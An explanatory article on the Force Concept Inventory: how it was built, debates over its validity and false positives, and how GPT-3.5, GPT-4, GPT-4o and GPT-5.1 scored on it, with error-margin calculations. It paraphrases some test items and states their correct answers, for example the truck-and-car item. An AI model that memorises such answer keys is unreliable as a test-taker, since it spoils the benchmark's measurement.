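# What a high score on the Force Concept Inventory or a similar test shows about a language model

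## What is a concept inventory, and how is one given to a language model?

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of whether people understand the basic ideas of a subject, rather than whether they can calculate with them. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which dates from 1992 and covers Newtonian mechanics, the physics of force and motion taught at the start of most introductory courses. The current version has 30 questions, called items, each with five answer options. None requires arithmetic, and the wrong options are based on real student mistakes. Teachers have given the test to tens of thousands of students, mostly to find out whether their teaching works.

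Since 2023, researchers have also given the FCI and similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treated the scores as a measure of how well a model understands physics. Whether a score supports that interpretation depends partly on what the test was designed to do.

### Why teachers wanted a test without formulas

Exams in introductory physics consist mostly of problems with a numerical answer, which a student solves by picking an equation and putting in the given values. A student can do this well with a poor grasp of what the equation means. For example, someone can work out that a force of 10 newtons gives a 2-kilogram block an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and still believe that a puck sliding over smooth ice needs a force to keep it going. That belief is a misconception, a stable mistaken idea that a person applies in many situations.

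Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), who introduced the test in *Force Concept Inventory*, suspected that ordinary exams hide such beliefs. Experienced teachers learn to avoid problems that are too hard for their classes, including most qualitative problems, which look simple but prove difficult when teachers read the students' answers. Students can get through the remaining problems with very little understanding.

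For *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (1985), Halloun and Hestenes tested nearly 1,500 students at Arizona State University on mathematics and, separately, on their qualitative ideas about motion. The two scores were only weakly correlated. On an early version of the tests, the correlation was 0.19 after some general reasoning items were removed from the mathematics part. They also compared four lecturers who taught the same chapters of the same textbook in very different styles. One had twice won awards for his teaching, but all four classes made the same small gain. Even the students who earned an A averaged only about 75% on the motion test at the end of the course. In 1998, Hestenes wrote that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

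### From the Mechanics Diagnostic Test to the FCI

The motion test of 1985 was the Mechanics Diagnostic Test, the direct predecessor of the FCI. Halloun and Hestenes worked on it for three years and gave successive versions to more than 1,000 college students. Students wrote out their own answers to the early versions, and the two researchers turned the wrong answers that reflected the most common misconceptions into answer options for the final version. A wrong option is called a distractor, and in a concept inventory a distractor is usually meant to attract people who hold a particular misconception.

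Physics professors and graduate students then criticised the drafts. Eleven graduate students took the test and agreed on every correct answer. Interviews with 22 introductory students showed that they understood the questions and the options. Halloun and Hestenes also examined the answers of 31 A students and found no signs of misleading wording. The reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the items agree better with one another, was high, at 0.86 before teaching and 0.89 after it. Perhaps most usefully, interviews showed that wrong answers were mostly beliefs and seldom guesses, because students almost always repeated their written answers, could usually give reasons for them, and did not give way easily when the interviewer discussed the question with them.

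The 1992 FCI took about half of its 29 questions from the older test but followed a more systematic plan. Hestenes and colleagues divided the Newtonian concept of force into six parts (the description of motion, Newton's three laws, the way forces add up, and the kinds of force) and wrote several questions for each. They also published a list of misconceptions with the answer options that suggest each one. Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students about their answers, and Hestenes interviewed 16 beginning graduate students. They threw out two questions that people misread more than half the time.

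Halloun, Hestenes, Richard Hake and Eugene Mosca produced the current version in 1995. According to PhysPort, a website that supplies tests to physics teachers, it has 30 questions, is less ambiguous than the earlier version, and makes right answers for wrong reasons less likely. Hestenes and Halloun (1995) noted in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* that scores barely changed.

Later inventories are supposed to follow much the same route. McGinness (2025), in *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory*, summarises a procedure that Wendy Adams and the Nobel laureate Carl Wieman published in 2011:

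1. Ask leading experts which concepts matter and how to define them.
2. Draft the questions.
3. Have students think aloud as they answer, which tests the wording and supplies the distractors.
4. Give the test to a large number of students and examine the statistics, item by item.

Not all developers do all this. McGinness mentions inventories whose developers chose the list of concepts at a faculty meeting, and others full of jargon that a beginner cannot understand.

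Even carefully written distractors miss some of the ideas students have. Rebello and Zollman (2004) gave students four FCI questions in open-ended form. About the same share answered correctly as on the multiple-choice version, but a significant percentage gave answers that matched none of the printed options. When Rebello and Zollman added those answers as new options, many students chose them. On the standard test, a person whose mistake isn't listed has to choose a different option.

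### One item: the truck and the car

Item 4 of the current version describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car, and the test-taker has to compare the forces they exert on each other. The forces are equal in strength, because Newton's third law holds that when two objects interact, each pushes on the other with the same force in the opposite direction, whatever their masses. The car is damaged more because the same force changes a lighter object's velocity faster. If the truck has ten times the car's mass, the car's velocity changes ten times as fast as the truck's.

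| Option, in paraphrase | What it suggests, on the 1992 list |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts the larger force | Greater mass means greater force |
| The car exerts the larger force | No misconception listed |
| Neither exerts a force; the car was simply in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
| The truck exerts a force on the car, which exerts none back | Greater mass means greater force |
| The forces are equal | The Newtonian answer |

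The first option reflects what Hestenes and colleagues call the dominance principle. Students picture an interaction as a struggle that the stronger side wins. Three of the 16 graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed still reasoned this way about a car pushing a truck.

One wrong answer might be a slip. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, looked for wrong answers that students tend to choose together, using 4,509 tests taken before a university mechanics course and 4,716 taken after it. Students who gave the truck the larger force also tended to choose a particular wrong option on two other third-law items, in which a car pushes a truck and one student pushes another. The pattern appeared among both men and women, before and after the course. This is good evidence that the distractor reflects something general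 in the way students think. Wells and colleagues are clear that their statistics cannot show whether it is a single belief or several smaller habits of thought.

### What the tests are for

Hestenes and Halloun name the evaluation of teaching as the most important use of the FCI. A teacher gives the test at the start of a course and again at the end, and compares the class averages. Since a class that starts high has less room to improve, the usual measure is the normalized gain, the fraction of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

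g = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

A class that goes from 40% to 60% has gained 20 points out of a possible 60, so g is 0.33. Hake's 1998 paper *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* used this measure in one of the comparisons that made the FCI famous. It covered 62 courses with 6,542 students, some of whom had taken the FCI and some the older diagnostic test. The 14 traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48.

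*What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (Lamkin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) observes that teachers typically use inventory results to grade the course, not the students. Hestenes and colleagues advised high schools against using FCI scores to sort beginners into regular and honours classes, because the test does not measure ability. They also pointed out that students can memorise the answers, which then mean very little. There is some dispute about what a high score shows about an individual student, even one who hasn't memorised the answers.

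Other subjects soon had their own inventories. Lamkin and colleagues list examples for natural selection, fluid mechanics and introductory programming, and there are others for statistics, chemistry and genetics. Physics has several more, including the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation and the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment.

### How a model takes the test

A student gets a booklet and about half an hour. To give the test to a language model, a researcher has to make a series of choices that never come up in a classroom, and the score depends on those choices as well as on the model.

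The first is the form of the question. The researcher can type out the item or send a screenshot of the page. The item about the truck and the car works as text. Another item asks which of five drawn paths a ball will follow after its string breaks, and nobody can answer it without the drawing. The researcher then needs a model that accepts pictures, or else has to describe the picture in words, which may give away part of the answer or lose part of the question. Researchers have studied separately how much the presentation changes the score.

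Next, the researcher normally opens a fresh conversation for each item. A model's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own previous answers, so a mistake on one item could carry over into the next. Some FCI items share an opening description or refer back to an earlier item. Wells and colleagues list five such groups, which make up half of the test. For these items, the researcher has to paste in the shared description every time.

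The same model can also give different answers to the same item. It produces text in small pieces, called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score z for each possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance there is in the draw:

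probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model is choosing only between the letters E and A, and E scores one unit higher. The model answers E about 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1, and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the model always picks the top-scoring token, though small numerical differences between runs can still occasionally change an answer. Some models do not let the user change the temperature.

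For this reason, a single pass through the 30 items is a weak measurement. A better design is to give the model each item several times, in a fresh conversation each time, and report how often it answers correctly. Ten trials of each item make 300 conversations. That is enough to distinguish an item the model always gets right from one it gets right about half the time, but the estimates are still rather rough. If the true rate on an item is 60%, the rate observed in ten trials will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. A hundred trials are a hundred draws from one model, not a class of a hundred students, so their spread doesn't measure the differences between people that an inventory's statistics normally describe.

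Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The same model can score differently at low and high effort, so a result is hard to interpret or repeat without the setting and the exact model version.

Finally, the researcher decides whether to ask for only a letter or for an explanation as well. A letter alone is easy to mark by computer. An explanation takes far more work to judge, but it lets the researcher compare the answer with the reasoning given for it. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer, because if the model writes the explanation first, that text becomes part of the input it uses to choose the letter.

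### Validity, false positives and false negatives

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score, so the same scores can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. In Hake's survey, for example, some students surely got items right for bad reasons, so their scores overstate what they understood. But Hake expected this to inflate the results of traditional and interactive courses about equally. If it did, the scores still show a difference between the two kinds of course.

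A false positive is a right answer given for a wrong reason. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, describe one on item 16, in which a car pushes a truck at constant speed. By Newton's third law, the car and the truck exert equal forces on each other. Some students chose that answer but explained that the forces must balance because the vehicles move at a constant speed. That rule applies to all the forces on one object, not to the forces two objects exert on each other. The same reasoning would have led to a wrong answer if the car had been speeding up.

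A false negative is a wrong answer from someone who understands the physics. In Hestenes's interviews, one graduate student showed a perfect grasp of every concept on the FCI but had missed several questions because of poor English. Carelessness or an unclear diagram can also cause false negatives. With a model, the obvious possible cause is misreading a picture. It may reason correctly about a ball on a broken string but choose the wrong answer because it mistakes a curved path in the drawing for the straight one.

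## What does a high score show about a student?

A teacher usually learns more from a wrong answer on the FCI than from a right one. In Swackhamer's interviews, students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely picked a wrong option, but Hestenes and colleagues called right answers for non-Newtonian reasons "fairly common". A score therefore tends to overstate what a student understands, and they advised teachers to treat it as an upper bound, except possibly when it is above about 80%.

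The test covers each part of the force concept with several questions in different settings, so a student who gets one item right by luck or bad reasoning will probably miss a related one. Hestenes and Halloun argued that one right answer is weak evidence of understanding, but that a right answer without understanding becomes less likely with every related item the student also gets right. They considered a near-perfect score a strong indicator of Newtonian thinking, though not a perfect one, because Newtonian physics takes more than recognising the right option.

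### The case for trusting the score

In 1995 Hestenes and Halloun proposed two thresholds. At 60%, or 18 of the 30 questions in the current version, a student has barely begun to use Newtonian concepts coherently. Students below that level typically confuse velocity with acceleration, believe that things other than forces influence motion, and cannot reliably say what exerts a force on an object. Above 85%, or at least 26 questions, they were confident in calling a student a confirmed Newtonian thinker. This is a high threshold, since the regular introductory course at Harvard averaged 77% after teaching in the 1992 data.

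The thresholds are based on interviews and on a strong correlation between FCI scores and other skills, such as solving mechanics problems. Hestenes and Halloun also gave the FCI several times to students entering an honours physics course, all of whom had exceptional academic records. Every student who scored below 60% had difficulty with the course, and those who scored above 60% did not, although Hestenes and Halloun describe their data as limited. They judged from interviews that a Newtonian thinker has a less than 10% chance of getting an item wrong, and thought it would be overkill to support this figure with the scores of physics professors.

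In *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, Hestenes (1998) suggested that far more students could state Newton's third law than understood it because students often respond to the form of technical language and miss its meaning. The FCI mostly avoids such language for this reason.

The three graduate students who wrongly answered the question about a car pushing a truck show the same gap. When Hestenes asked them to draw the forces on each vehicle, none could do it correctly. Their confusion went well beyond that one question. They mixed up the balance of forces on one object with the equal forces that two objects exert on each other, and they had trouble deciding which object acted on which. After some questioning, all three saw that unequal forces would let the two vehicles speed up with no outside push, and they corrected their mistakes.

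Students who memorise the answers soon forget them. Hestenes put the half-life of such rote learning at a few days. In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes suggested that this happens because the wrong options remain so convincing to students who lack the concept that they override the memorised answer. If they are right, forgetting partly protects the test from memorisation, at least when people take it.

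### The dispute over factor analysis

Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*, doubted that the score measures understanding of a single concept. They used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between all pairs of questions. The third-law questions, for example, form a factor if students who get one of them right also tend to get the others right, whatever they score on the rest of the test.

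Huffman and Heller found at most two factors in students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory, where one might expect about six because Hestenes and colleagues had divided the force concept into six parts. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues, 2018) reports that they found two factors among 145 high-school students, Newton's third law and the kinds of force, and only the second among 750 university students. Huffman and Heller concluded that the items seemed "only loosely related to each other" and that teachers should be cautious about assuming the test measures students' understanding of a force concept.

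Hestenes and Halloun replied that they meant the six parts to describe Newton's concept, not how students think. Most of the students tested had not yet grasped that concept, so false positives could easily hide any pattern in their right answers. A fair statistical test would need people who had grasped it, such as physics professors. Hestenes and Halloun guaranteed that every question would then correlate almost perfectly with every other.

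Heller and Huffman then looked at 103 university students who scored above 85% and still found very weak correlations. Of the 300 they could calculate, only 22 were above 0.19. In their view, even a high score did not show that a student had a coherent concept of force.

Halloun and Hestenes answered with some arithmetic. For two questions, let R be the number of students who get both right, W the number who get both wrong, and x and y the numbers who miss only the first or only the second. The correlation is

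r = (RW − xy) / √[(W + x)(R + y)(W + y)(R + x)]

Suppose 500 students answer two questions on the test. If 499 get both right and one misses both, the correlation r between the questions is 1. If 498 get both right and the other two each miss a different question, r is −0.002. The two groups understand the physics about equally well, but the correlation drops from its maximum to almost nothing. If everybody gets both right, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

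Halloun and Hestenes were right on this point, and Heller and Huffman's correlations do not show that high scorers lack a coherent concept. But the earlier guarantee about physics professors fails for the same reason, since their correlations would be undefined if they all got full marks. The arithmetic also gives no evidence that high scorers have a coherent concept. For that claim, Halloun and Hestenes relied on interviews, other tests, and their long experience with such students. Both sides accepted the FCI as the best test available for evaluating introductory courses, and both urged caution about the results of individual students.

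### One ability or several?

Later researchers had larger samples and better statistics. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, used the tests of 2,802 students at the start of a mechanics course at Ohio State University. Item response theory treats each answer as a matter of probability, which depends on the student's ability, θ, and on three properties of the item:

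probability of a right answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students, and c is the chance that a student of very low ability gets it right. An average student has a θ of 0, and each unit of θ is one standard deviation. Item 26 is the one the fewest students got right. With the fitted values, an average student has about a 4% chance of getting it right, and a student two standard deviations above average has about an 88% chance.

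Wang and Bao found that a model with a single ability fits the data reasonably well. The largest factor was about five times the size of any other, both before and after the course. This is a decent reason to add up the answers into one score, but it doesn't show what that ability is. A general talent for school physics might produce a similar pattern. Skill at taking tests is a less likely explanation. Yasuda and colleagues cite work by Seth DeVore and two co-authors, who found that tricks such as avoiding "none of the above" have little effect on the total score, though they may matter on single items.

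Stewart and colleagues analysed 4,716 tests taken after a university mechanics course, using a model that gave each student several abilities. Nine abilities fitted the answers best. Much of this structure came from the layout of the test, because answers tend to go together on items that share an opening description and on pairs of very similar questions. When they removed those items, six abilities remained, but these had little to do with the structure of Newtonian mechanics. A model based on the principles an expert uses to solve each item worked better. It distinguished the first law from the second, for example, and fitted the answers better than the six-part scheme of 1992.

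These problems don't invalidate the total score, but they do mean that a teacher should not conclude much from a student's result on the few items meant to measure one law.

Single answers are less reliable still. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the test twice to 100 students in the first week of a course on electricity and magnetism, with no review of mechanics in between. The test had good internal consistency, but 31% of the answers changed from the first test to the second, or about nine per student. Yet Stewart and colleagues describe the repeatability of the FCI as good. A total score can stay much the same when answers change, because some changes are from wrong to right, others from right to wrong, and others from one wrong option to another.

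### How often are students right for the wrong reason?

The physicist David Griffiths worried that the FCI might penalise good students. He constructed a valid physical argument for every option of an item about adding forces in the 1992 version. Hestenes replied that nobody who understood the concepts had missed the question. Its real fault was that too many students chose the right answer for non-Newtonian reasons. The 1995 revision dropped the item, and scores went down slightly.

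Yasuda and colleagues measured the problem on four items of the current version. They added subquestions, each testing one idea the item requires, and gave the longer test to 1,145 students at four Japanese universities at the start of their physics courses. For item 7, about the ball on a broken string, the two subquestions ask for the directions of the force on the ball and of its velocity just after the break. In earlier interviews, some students had chosen the correct straight path because they thought a force was carrying the ball along it. Yasuda and colleagues counted a right answer as a false positive if the student missed any of the item's subquestions.

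The rates varied a lot between items. The table shows them for students who got 15 of the original 30 questions right, next to the values of c from Wang and Bao's analysis. Blind guessing among five options would give a c of 20%.

| Item | Students with a false positive, at a score of 15 | Chance of a right answer at very low ability (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, forces on a ball in a channel | 11% | 8% |
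| 6, similar to item 7 | 57% | 23% |
| 7, ball on a broken string | 62% | 24% |
| 16, car pushing a truck at constant speed | 55% | 34% |

The two methods and student populations are quite different, but the results agree on which items are easy to get right without understanding. In both sets of results, these items are atypical. Wang and Bao estimated c at below 20% on 21 of the 30 items, which means that the weakest students do worse on them than they would by guessing, as expected if the distractors attract people who lack the concept.

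For students with 10 to 19 right answers, false positives on these four items alone made up roughly 12% to 16% of the score. For students with a perfect score, the share was about 2%, or roughly half a point. This supports the view that high scores are more trustworthy, although even these students sometimes missed a subquestion. The estimate of false positives is too high when students slip on a subquestion they understand, and too low when bad reasoning happens to give the right answers to the subquestions. Yasuda and colleagues expect underestimates to be more common.

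Nobody has measured the other 26 items in the same way. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues estimated their rates from 500 Japanese students' results on item 5, and concluded that some students' true score could be less than half their raw score. Because the estimate relies on only one item, it is much rougher than the measured rates.

Other tests have the same weakness. *Applying a resources framework to analysis of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (Smith and Wittmann, 2007) compared students' answers to several questions about the same kind of situation and found false positives, especially on Newton's third law. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (Savage and Rebello, 2025) removed the answer options from three questions of a test on energy and momentum and asked 1,131 students to explain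 their answers in writing. In one question, a bullet hits a block of steel and a block of wood. One student correctly wrote that the steel block moves faster, but wrongly thought that momentum is not conserved when the bullet hits the wood. This student would probably have got the point on the multiple-choice version.

### Does the score mean the same in another population?

These findings come from particular groups of students, mostly in the United States and Japan. They apply to another group only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Invariance can fail even within one classroom. Stewart and colleagues mention an analysis of the same 4,716 tests by Adrienne Traxler and others, which found eight items substantially biased towards men and two towards women.

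The newest comparison is between countries. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) studied 4,750 students in the United States and 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg, nearly all of them tested before their course. They used a map of the skills each item requires, such as handling vectors or reading a graph, to check whether students with the same skills were equally likely to answer correctly in both countries. They classified the difference as high on 14 of the 30 items and moderate on nine more. On item 24, 63% of the American students answered correctly, against 8% of the South Africans. On item 17, about the forces on a lift, 56% of the South Africans answered correctly, against 14% of the Americans.

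Naylor and colleagues conclude that the skill map applies in both countries, because two slightly different versions of it led to the same classification. They also conclude that the differences between the countries' results probably reflect how their students reason. Neither conclusion is secure. Two similar maps can lead to the same classification even if neither fits both countries. The labels "high" and "moderate" depend largely on raw success rates, so an item can get a high rating just because one group knows less physics.

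Some of the success rates are also hard to believe. Only 6% of the American students got item 19 right and 7% got item 9 right, compared with 67% and 48% of Wang and Bao's students, who were also tested before their course. In *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues (2021) tested 353 students at the same South African university, and more of them chose one particular wrong option on item 17 than chose the right one. Real differences between classes may explain part of this, but a scoring or numbering error on some items seems at least as likely, so the count of 14 is uncertain until someone checks. Naylor and colleagues were still right to test the assumption, even though both groups were first-year physics students taking the same 30 questions.

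### What a student's score rests on

A teacher who takes a high score as a sign of understanding relies on several assumptions. These are reasonable for most students, though some are better supported than others. None of them automatically holds for a language model, and there is a formal argument that a test designed for people can fail when given to a model.

- The student has not memorised the answers, or has forgotten them by the time of the test.
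- The distractors attract people who lack the concept, so they do no better than chance on most items.
- Bad reasoning that gives the right answer on one item gives a wrong answer on a related one. This is why false positives become rarer as scores rise.
- A student who understands the physics can read the question and the drawing, and seldom misses an item.
- The total is stable from one sitting to the next, even if single answers are not.
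- High scorers also have related skills that the test does not measure directly, such as drawing the forces on an object or solving a problem.
- The test measures the same thing in this student as in the people on whom researchers validated it.

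## How high do models score, and how evenly across the questions?

In early 2023 GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got about half of the FCI right. Its successor, GPT-4, got 93%, which is higher than nearly all students score at the end of a university course. But in 2026 the much newer GPT-5.1 averaged 76% on 20 of the 30 items, which it received as screenshots instead of typed text. Its performance was very uneven across these items, since it answered eleven of them correctly in all 100 attempts but never got three of the others right.

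### The first scores, in 2023

West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, tested GPT-3.5 in February 2023 and GPT-4 in March, shortly after its release. ChatGPT users could not yet submit pictures, so West typed the items out. He left four unchanged, slightly reworded six, and replaced the drawings in thirteen with descriptions.

He tried to write descriptions that didn't hint at the answers. In his version of the question about a ball on a broken string, the ball is moving north when the string breaks, and the options are paths such as "north in a straight line". He avoided describing a path as "tangential to the circle" because physics texts mention tangents and circular motion together so often that a model might pick that option by word association alone. He left out seven items because describing their drawings would have changed the task too much.

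GPT-3.5 chose the right answer on 15 of the 23 items (65%) and GPT-4 on 22 (96%). The median score of 415 students at the end of a 2018 course was 56%, but they took all 30 items with the drawings. West thought one could argue that the seven omitted items count as failures, which would lower GPT-3.5's score to 50%.

GPT-4 missed only item 26, about a box that someone pushes against friction. Its answer would be correct if air resistance mattered, but students normally assume it does not. When West added an instruction to neglect air resistance, the model chose the standard answer.

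West also asked for a brief explanation with each answer and marked it as he would an expert's. He was the only marker, and he knew that a model had written the explanations.

| West's judgement of the explanation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly correct, with a minor error | 5 | 3 |
| Far off | 8 | 0 |

All five of GPT-3.5's nearly correct explanations accompanied right answers, so a third of its right answers came with a false statement. For example, on an item about a rocket whose engine starts to push it sideways, it correctly chose the option that the speed increases but added that the rocket moves in a circle. The eight poor explanations accompanied the eight wrong answers, four of which were on items that originally had drawings and depend heavily on directions. For the ball on the string, GPT-3.5 wrote that the ball would continue along the tangent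 but placed the tangent to the east, although the ball was moving north.

To see how stable the answers were, West had each model regenerate every response three times. GPT-4 never changed an answer. GPT-3.5 changed its answer repeatedly only on some of the eight items it had got badly wrong. On two other items, its answers varied but were mostly right.

He then asked the models to answer as a high-school student who had never studied physics, hoping teachers could use them to preview their students' mistakes. Neither model was much use for this. West scored them on the items where his students' most popular answer before the course was wrong, giving more credit for options that more students had chosen. Always choosing the most popular answer would score 100, and random guessing would score 58. GPT-3.5 scored 63. GPT-4 scored only 36, because it kept choosing the correct answers.

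In April, West added the seven missing items for *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) so that the results would be comparable with Gerd Kortemeyer's earlier test of GPT-3.5, which had included such items. Putting them into text turned some of them into different questions. Items 19 and 20 show the positions of moving objects at successive moments, and a text version has to give those positions as numbers, which encourages calculation.

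On the full test, GPT-3.5 answered 15 of 30 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 28, missing items 19 and 26. GPT-3.5 fell below Hestenes and Halloun's entry threshold of 60%, while GPT-4 was well above their mastery threshold of 85%. Among West's students, GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 39th percentile and GPT-4 above the 96th. West judged 26 of GPT-4's 30 explanations fully correct. On item 19, GPT-4 calculated everything correctly but drew an illogical conclusion at the last step.

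This time he regenerated the responses up to ten times. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied significantly. Most of GPT-4's did not vary at all, and its two wrong answers were as stable as the rest.

West found a weakness when he asked GPT-4 three questions in everyday language. In one, a parent says that a big toy truck pushed off a table lands farther away than a child's small toy car, and asks whether this is because the truck is bulkier. GPT-4 replied that the truck's greater mass could give it more momentum and carry it farther. But the distance depends on how fast each toy leaves the table, and the parent may have pushed harder. West based the question on an FCI item that GPT-4 had answered correctly. He concedes that his version is harder, and other people got better replies with different wording, so these three questions are only weak evidence that the score may depend on the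 style of the test.

### GPT-4o on four engineering tests

Once models could accept images, researchers no longer had to rewrite the items. In a 2025 conference paper, *An Assessment of ChatGPT 4o’s Performance on Mechanical Engineering Concept Inventories*, Gao, Merzdorf and colleagues gave GPT-4o the FCI and three related tests, with screenshots of the drawings, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Two engineering professors graded the responses independently and agreed on 29 of the 30 FCI items.

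| Test | All items | Items with a picture | Items without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory | 20 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Materials Concept Inventory | 21 of 30 | 6 of 9 | 15 of 21 |
| Mechanics Baseline Test | 10 of 26 | 8 of 24 | 2 of 2 |
| Mechanics of Materials Concept Inventory | 11 of 28 | 11 of 28 | none |

GPT-4o scored 67% on the FCI, far below the 93% that West had reported for the older GPT-4. This is poor evidence that the newer model was worse at mechanics, because GPT-4o got every item without a picture right, and West had turned all his pictures into words. In several cases, the professors found that GPT-4o had reasoned correctly from a picture but still chosen the wrong option.

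GPT-4o also made errors on questions without pictures, missing six text items on the Materials Concept Inventory. Its score on picture items ranged from 33% on the Mechanics Baseline Test to 67% on the materials test. Gao and colleagues also asked it to draw five free-body diagrams, which are simple sketches of the forces on an object. It produced elaborate three-dimensional illustrations instead and failed all five, at least partly because of limits in its image generation.

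### GPT-5.1 at Duke University

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) give the most detailed figures for how a model's score varies from item to item. They chose 20 of the 30 FCI items, without explaining the selection, and sent GPT-5.1 a screenshot of each question and its options in 100 separate conversations per item. They set the temperature to 1.0 and allowed only a single letter as the answer.

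GPT-5.1 gave 1,525 right answers out of 2,000, or 76.25%. Very few items had a success rate anywhere near that average.

| Number of items | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 100 |
| 3 | 98 |
| 3 | about 44 on average |
| 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.1 never got three of the items right, and on two of those it chose the same wrong option all 100 times. Its answer hardly ever changed on 16 of the 20 items. Students are much less consistent. In the experiment by Lasry and colleagues, they changed 31% of their answers between two tests in the same week.

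Deutsch and Oca used the same procedure with 26 of the 32 items of the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism, and GPT-5.1 averaged 57.12%. It again got eleven items right every time, and it got two others wrong every time. On the remaining thirteen it averaged about 30%, with rates as low as 2% on some.

They then showed 38 engineering students two of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 had chosen in most trials, each with a short justification by the model. Thirty-six students rejected the mechanics answer and 34 rejected the electricity answer. So a model can repeatedly make an error that most people with some training recognise.

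An answer letter alone doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, offer a likely explanation for at least some of the failures. They gave 17 combinations of OpenAI model and reasoning effort a modified version of the broken-string item, with a new drawing, 40 times each. The models consistently wrote that the ball would fly off along the tangent. Many of them then picked an arrow that was not the tangent, without expressing much doubt.

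The settings probably lowered GPT-5.1's score too. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* that OpenAI's programming interface does not let researchers set the temperature of its reasoning models at medium or high reasoning effort. Deutsch and Oca did set it, so they probably tested GPT-5.1 with little or no reasoning. They also restricted the output to one letter, so the model could not work through the problem in its visible answer either. When Tufino and colleagues gave the closely related GPT-5.2 an unpublished test of relative motion, it scored 73% with reasoning off and about 86% with it on.

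### How precise is a score of 76%?

The usual margin of error for a percentage depends on the share of right answers, p, and the number of answers, N:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

In Deutsch and Oca's test of GPT-5.1, p = 0.7625 and N = 2,000, which gives a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points. This appears to be a very precise measurement of the model's grasp of mechanics.

But this formula assumes 2,000 independent answers, and these came from asking 20 questions 100 times each. They show quite precisely how GPT-5.1 does on these 20 questions, but little about how it would do on others. A different 20 questions about force and motion might include more of the kind it always gets right, or more of the kind it never gets right.

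To estimate that uncertainty, treat each item as one observation. The 20 observations are eleven scores of 1.00, three of 0.98, three of 0, and three that average 0.44. Their mean is 0.7625 and their standard deviation, s, is about 0.39. For k items, the margin is

margin = 1.96 × s / √k

With k = 20, this is about 17 points, nine times the first figure. GPT-5.1's success rate on questions of this kind, presented in this way, could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 93%. That range includes both the entry and mastery thresholds.

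Even 17 points is slightly too low, because the proper multiplier for a sample of 20 is 2.09, which gives 18 points. The calculation also assumes that the three items in the middle all had the same success rate, and any difference between them would widen the margin. Many FCI items share a description or closely resemble each other, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated questions. The margin is also a rough guide because nobody drew the items at random from all possible questions about mechanics. Hestenes and colleagues wrote them to cover a plan, and Deutsch and Oca then made their own selection.

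More trials would hardly help. Suppose a researcher gives a model k items n times each. Let B be the variance between the items' true success rates, and W the average variance from one trial of an item to the next. Then

margin = 1.96 × √((B + W/n) / k)

Extra trials shrink only W/n. In the Duke data, B is about 0.148 and W only about 0.040, because most items nearly always gave the same result. With those values, the formula gives the following margins:

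| Items | Trials per item | Total answers | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 17.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 9.5 |

Eighty different questions, asked once each, would say more about the model's grasp of mechanics than 20 questions asked a thousand times.

Repeated trials do help measure performance on a particular item. After 100 failures in 100 trials, the true success rate is very probably below 3%. If the only question is how GPT-5.1 does on these same 20 items, the margin is about 0.9 points, even smaller than the first formula gives.

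The ten omitted items leave some doubt about the score on the full FCI as well. GPT-5.1's average on all 30 items would have been 51% if it had got those ten wrong every time, and 84% if it had got them right every time. Even the higher average is just short of the 85% threshold for a confirmed Newtonian thinker, so GPT-5.1 would not have met it with these screenshots and settings.

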